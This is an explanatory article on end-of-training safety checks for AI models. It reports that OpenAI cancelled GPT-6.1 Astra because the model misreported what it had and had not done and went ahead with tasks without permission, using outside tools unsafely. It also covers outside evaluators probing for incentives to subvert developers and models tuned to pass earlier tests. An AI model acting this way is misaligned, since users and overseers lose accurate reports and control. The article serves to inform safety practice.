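In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Counting these attempts matters for end-of-training safety because they show how the model might behave if the safeguard failed or were removed.

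Outside organisations have begun to check some of this evidence. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess models during training and internal use. Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether training avoided giving models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He argues that the arrangement falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

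On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on capability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, starting with the ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

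### A finished model that failed its tests

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in September. According to thezvi, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said that this case was separate from that of the models whose training it had paused.

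The end-of-training criterion exists for cases like this one. OpenAI released nothing and kept the earlier model in use, much like a Seldonian algorithm that finds no solution. The case also shows that a newer model can be less safe than the one before it. Astra had made no attempts to compromise surrounding systems in OpenAI's test, but that result did not guarantee that its successor would be safe.

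OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and future versions of GPT-6. Testing successive candidates again creates the risk that one will pass by chance. Developers may also train a model to avoid the failures found in earlier tests, which can improve its scores on those tests more than its behaviour elsewhere. The final test should therefore use tasks that did not influence training.
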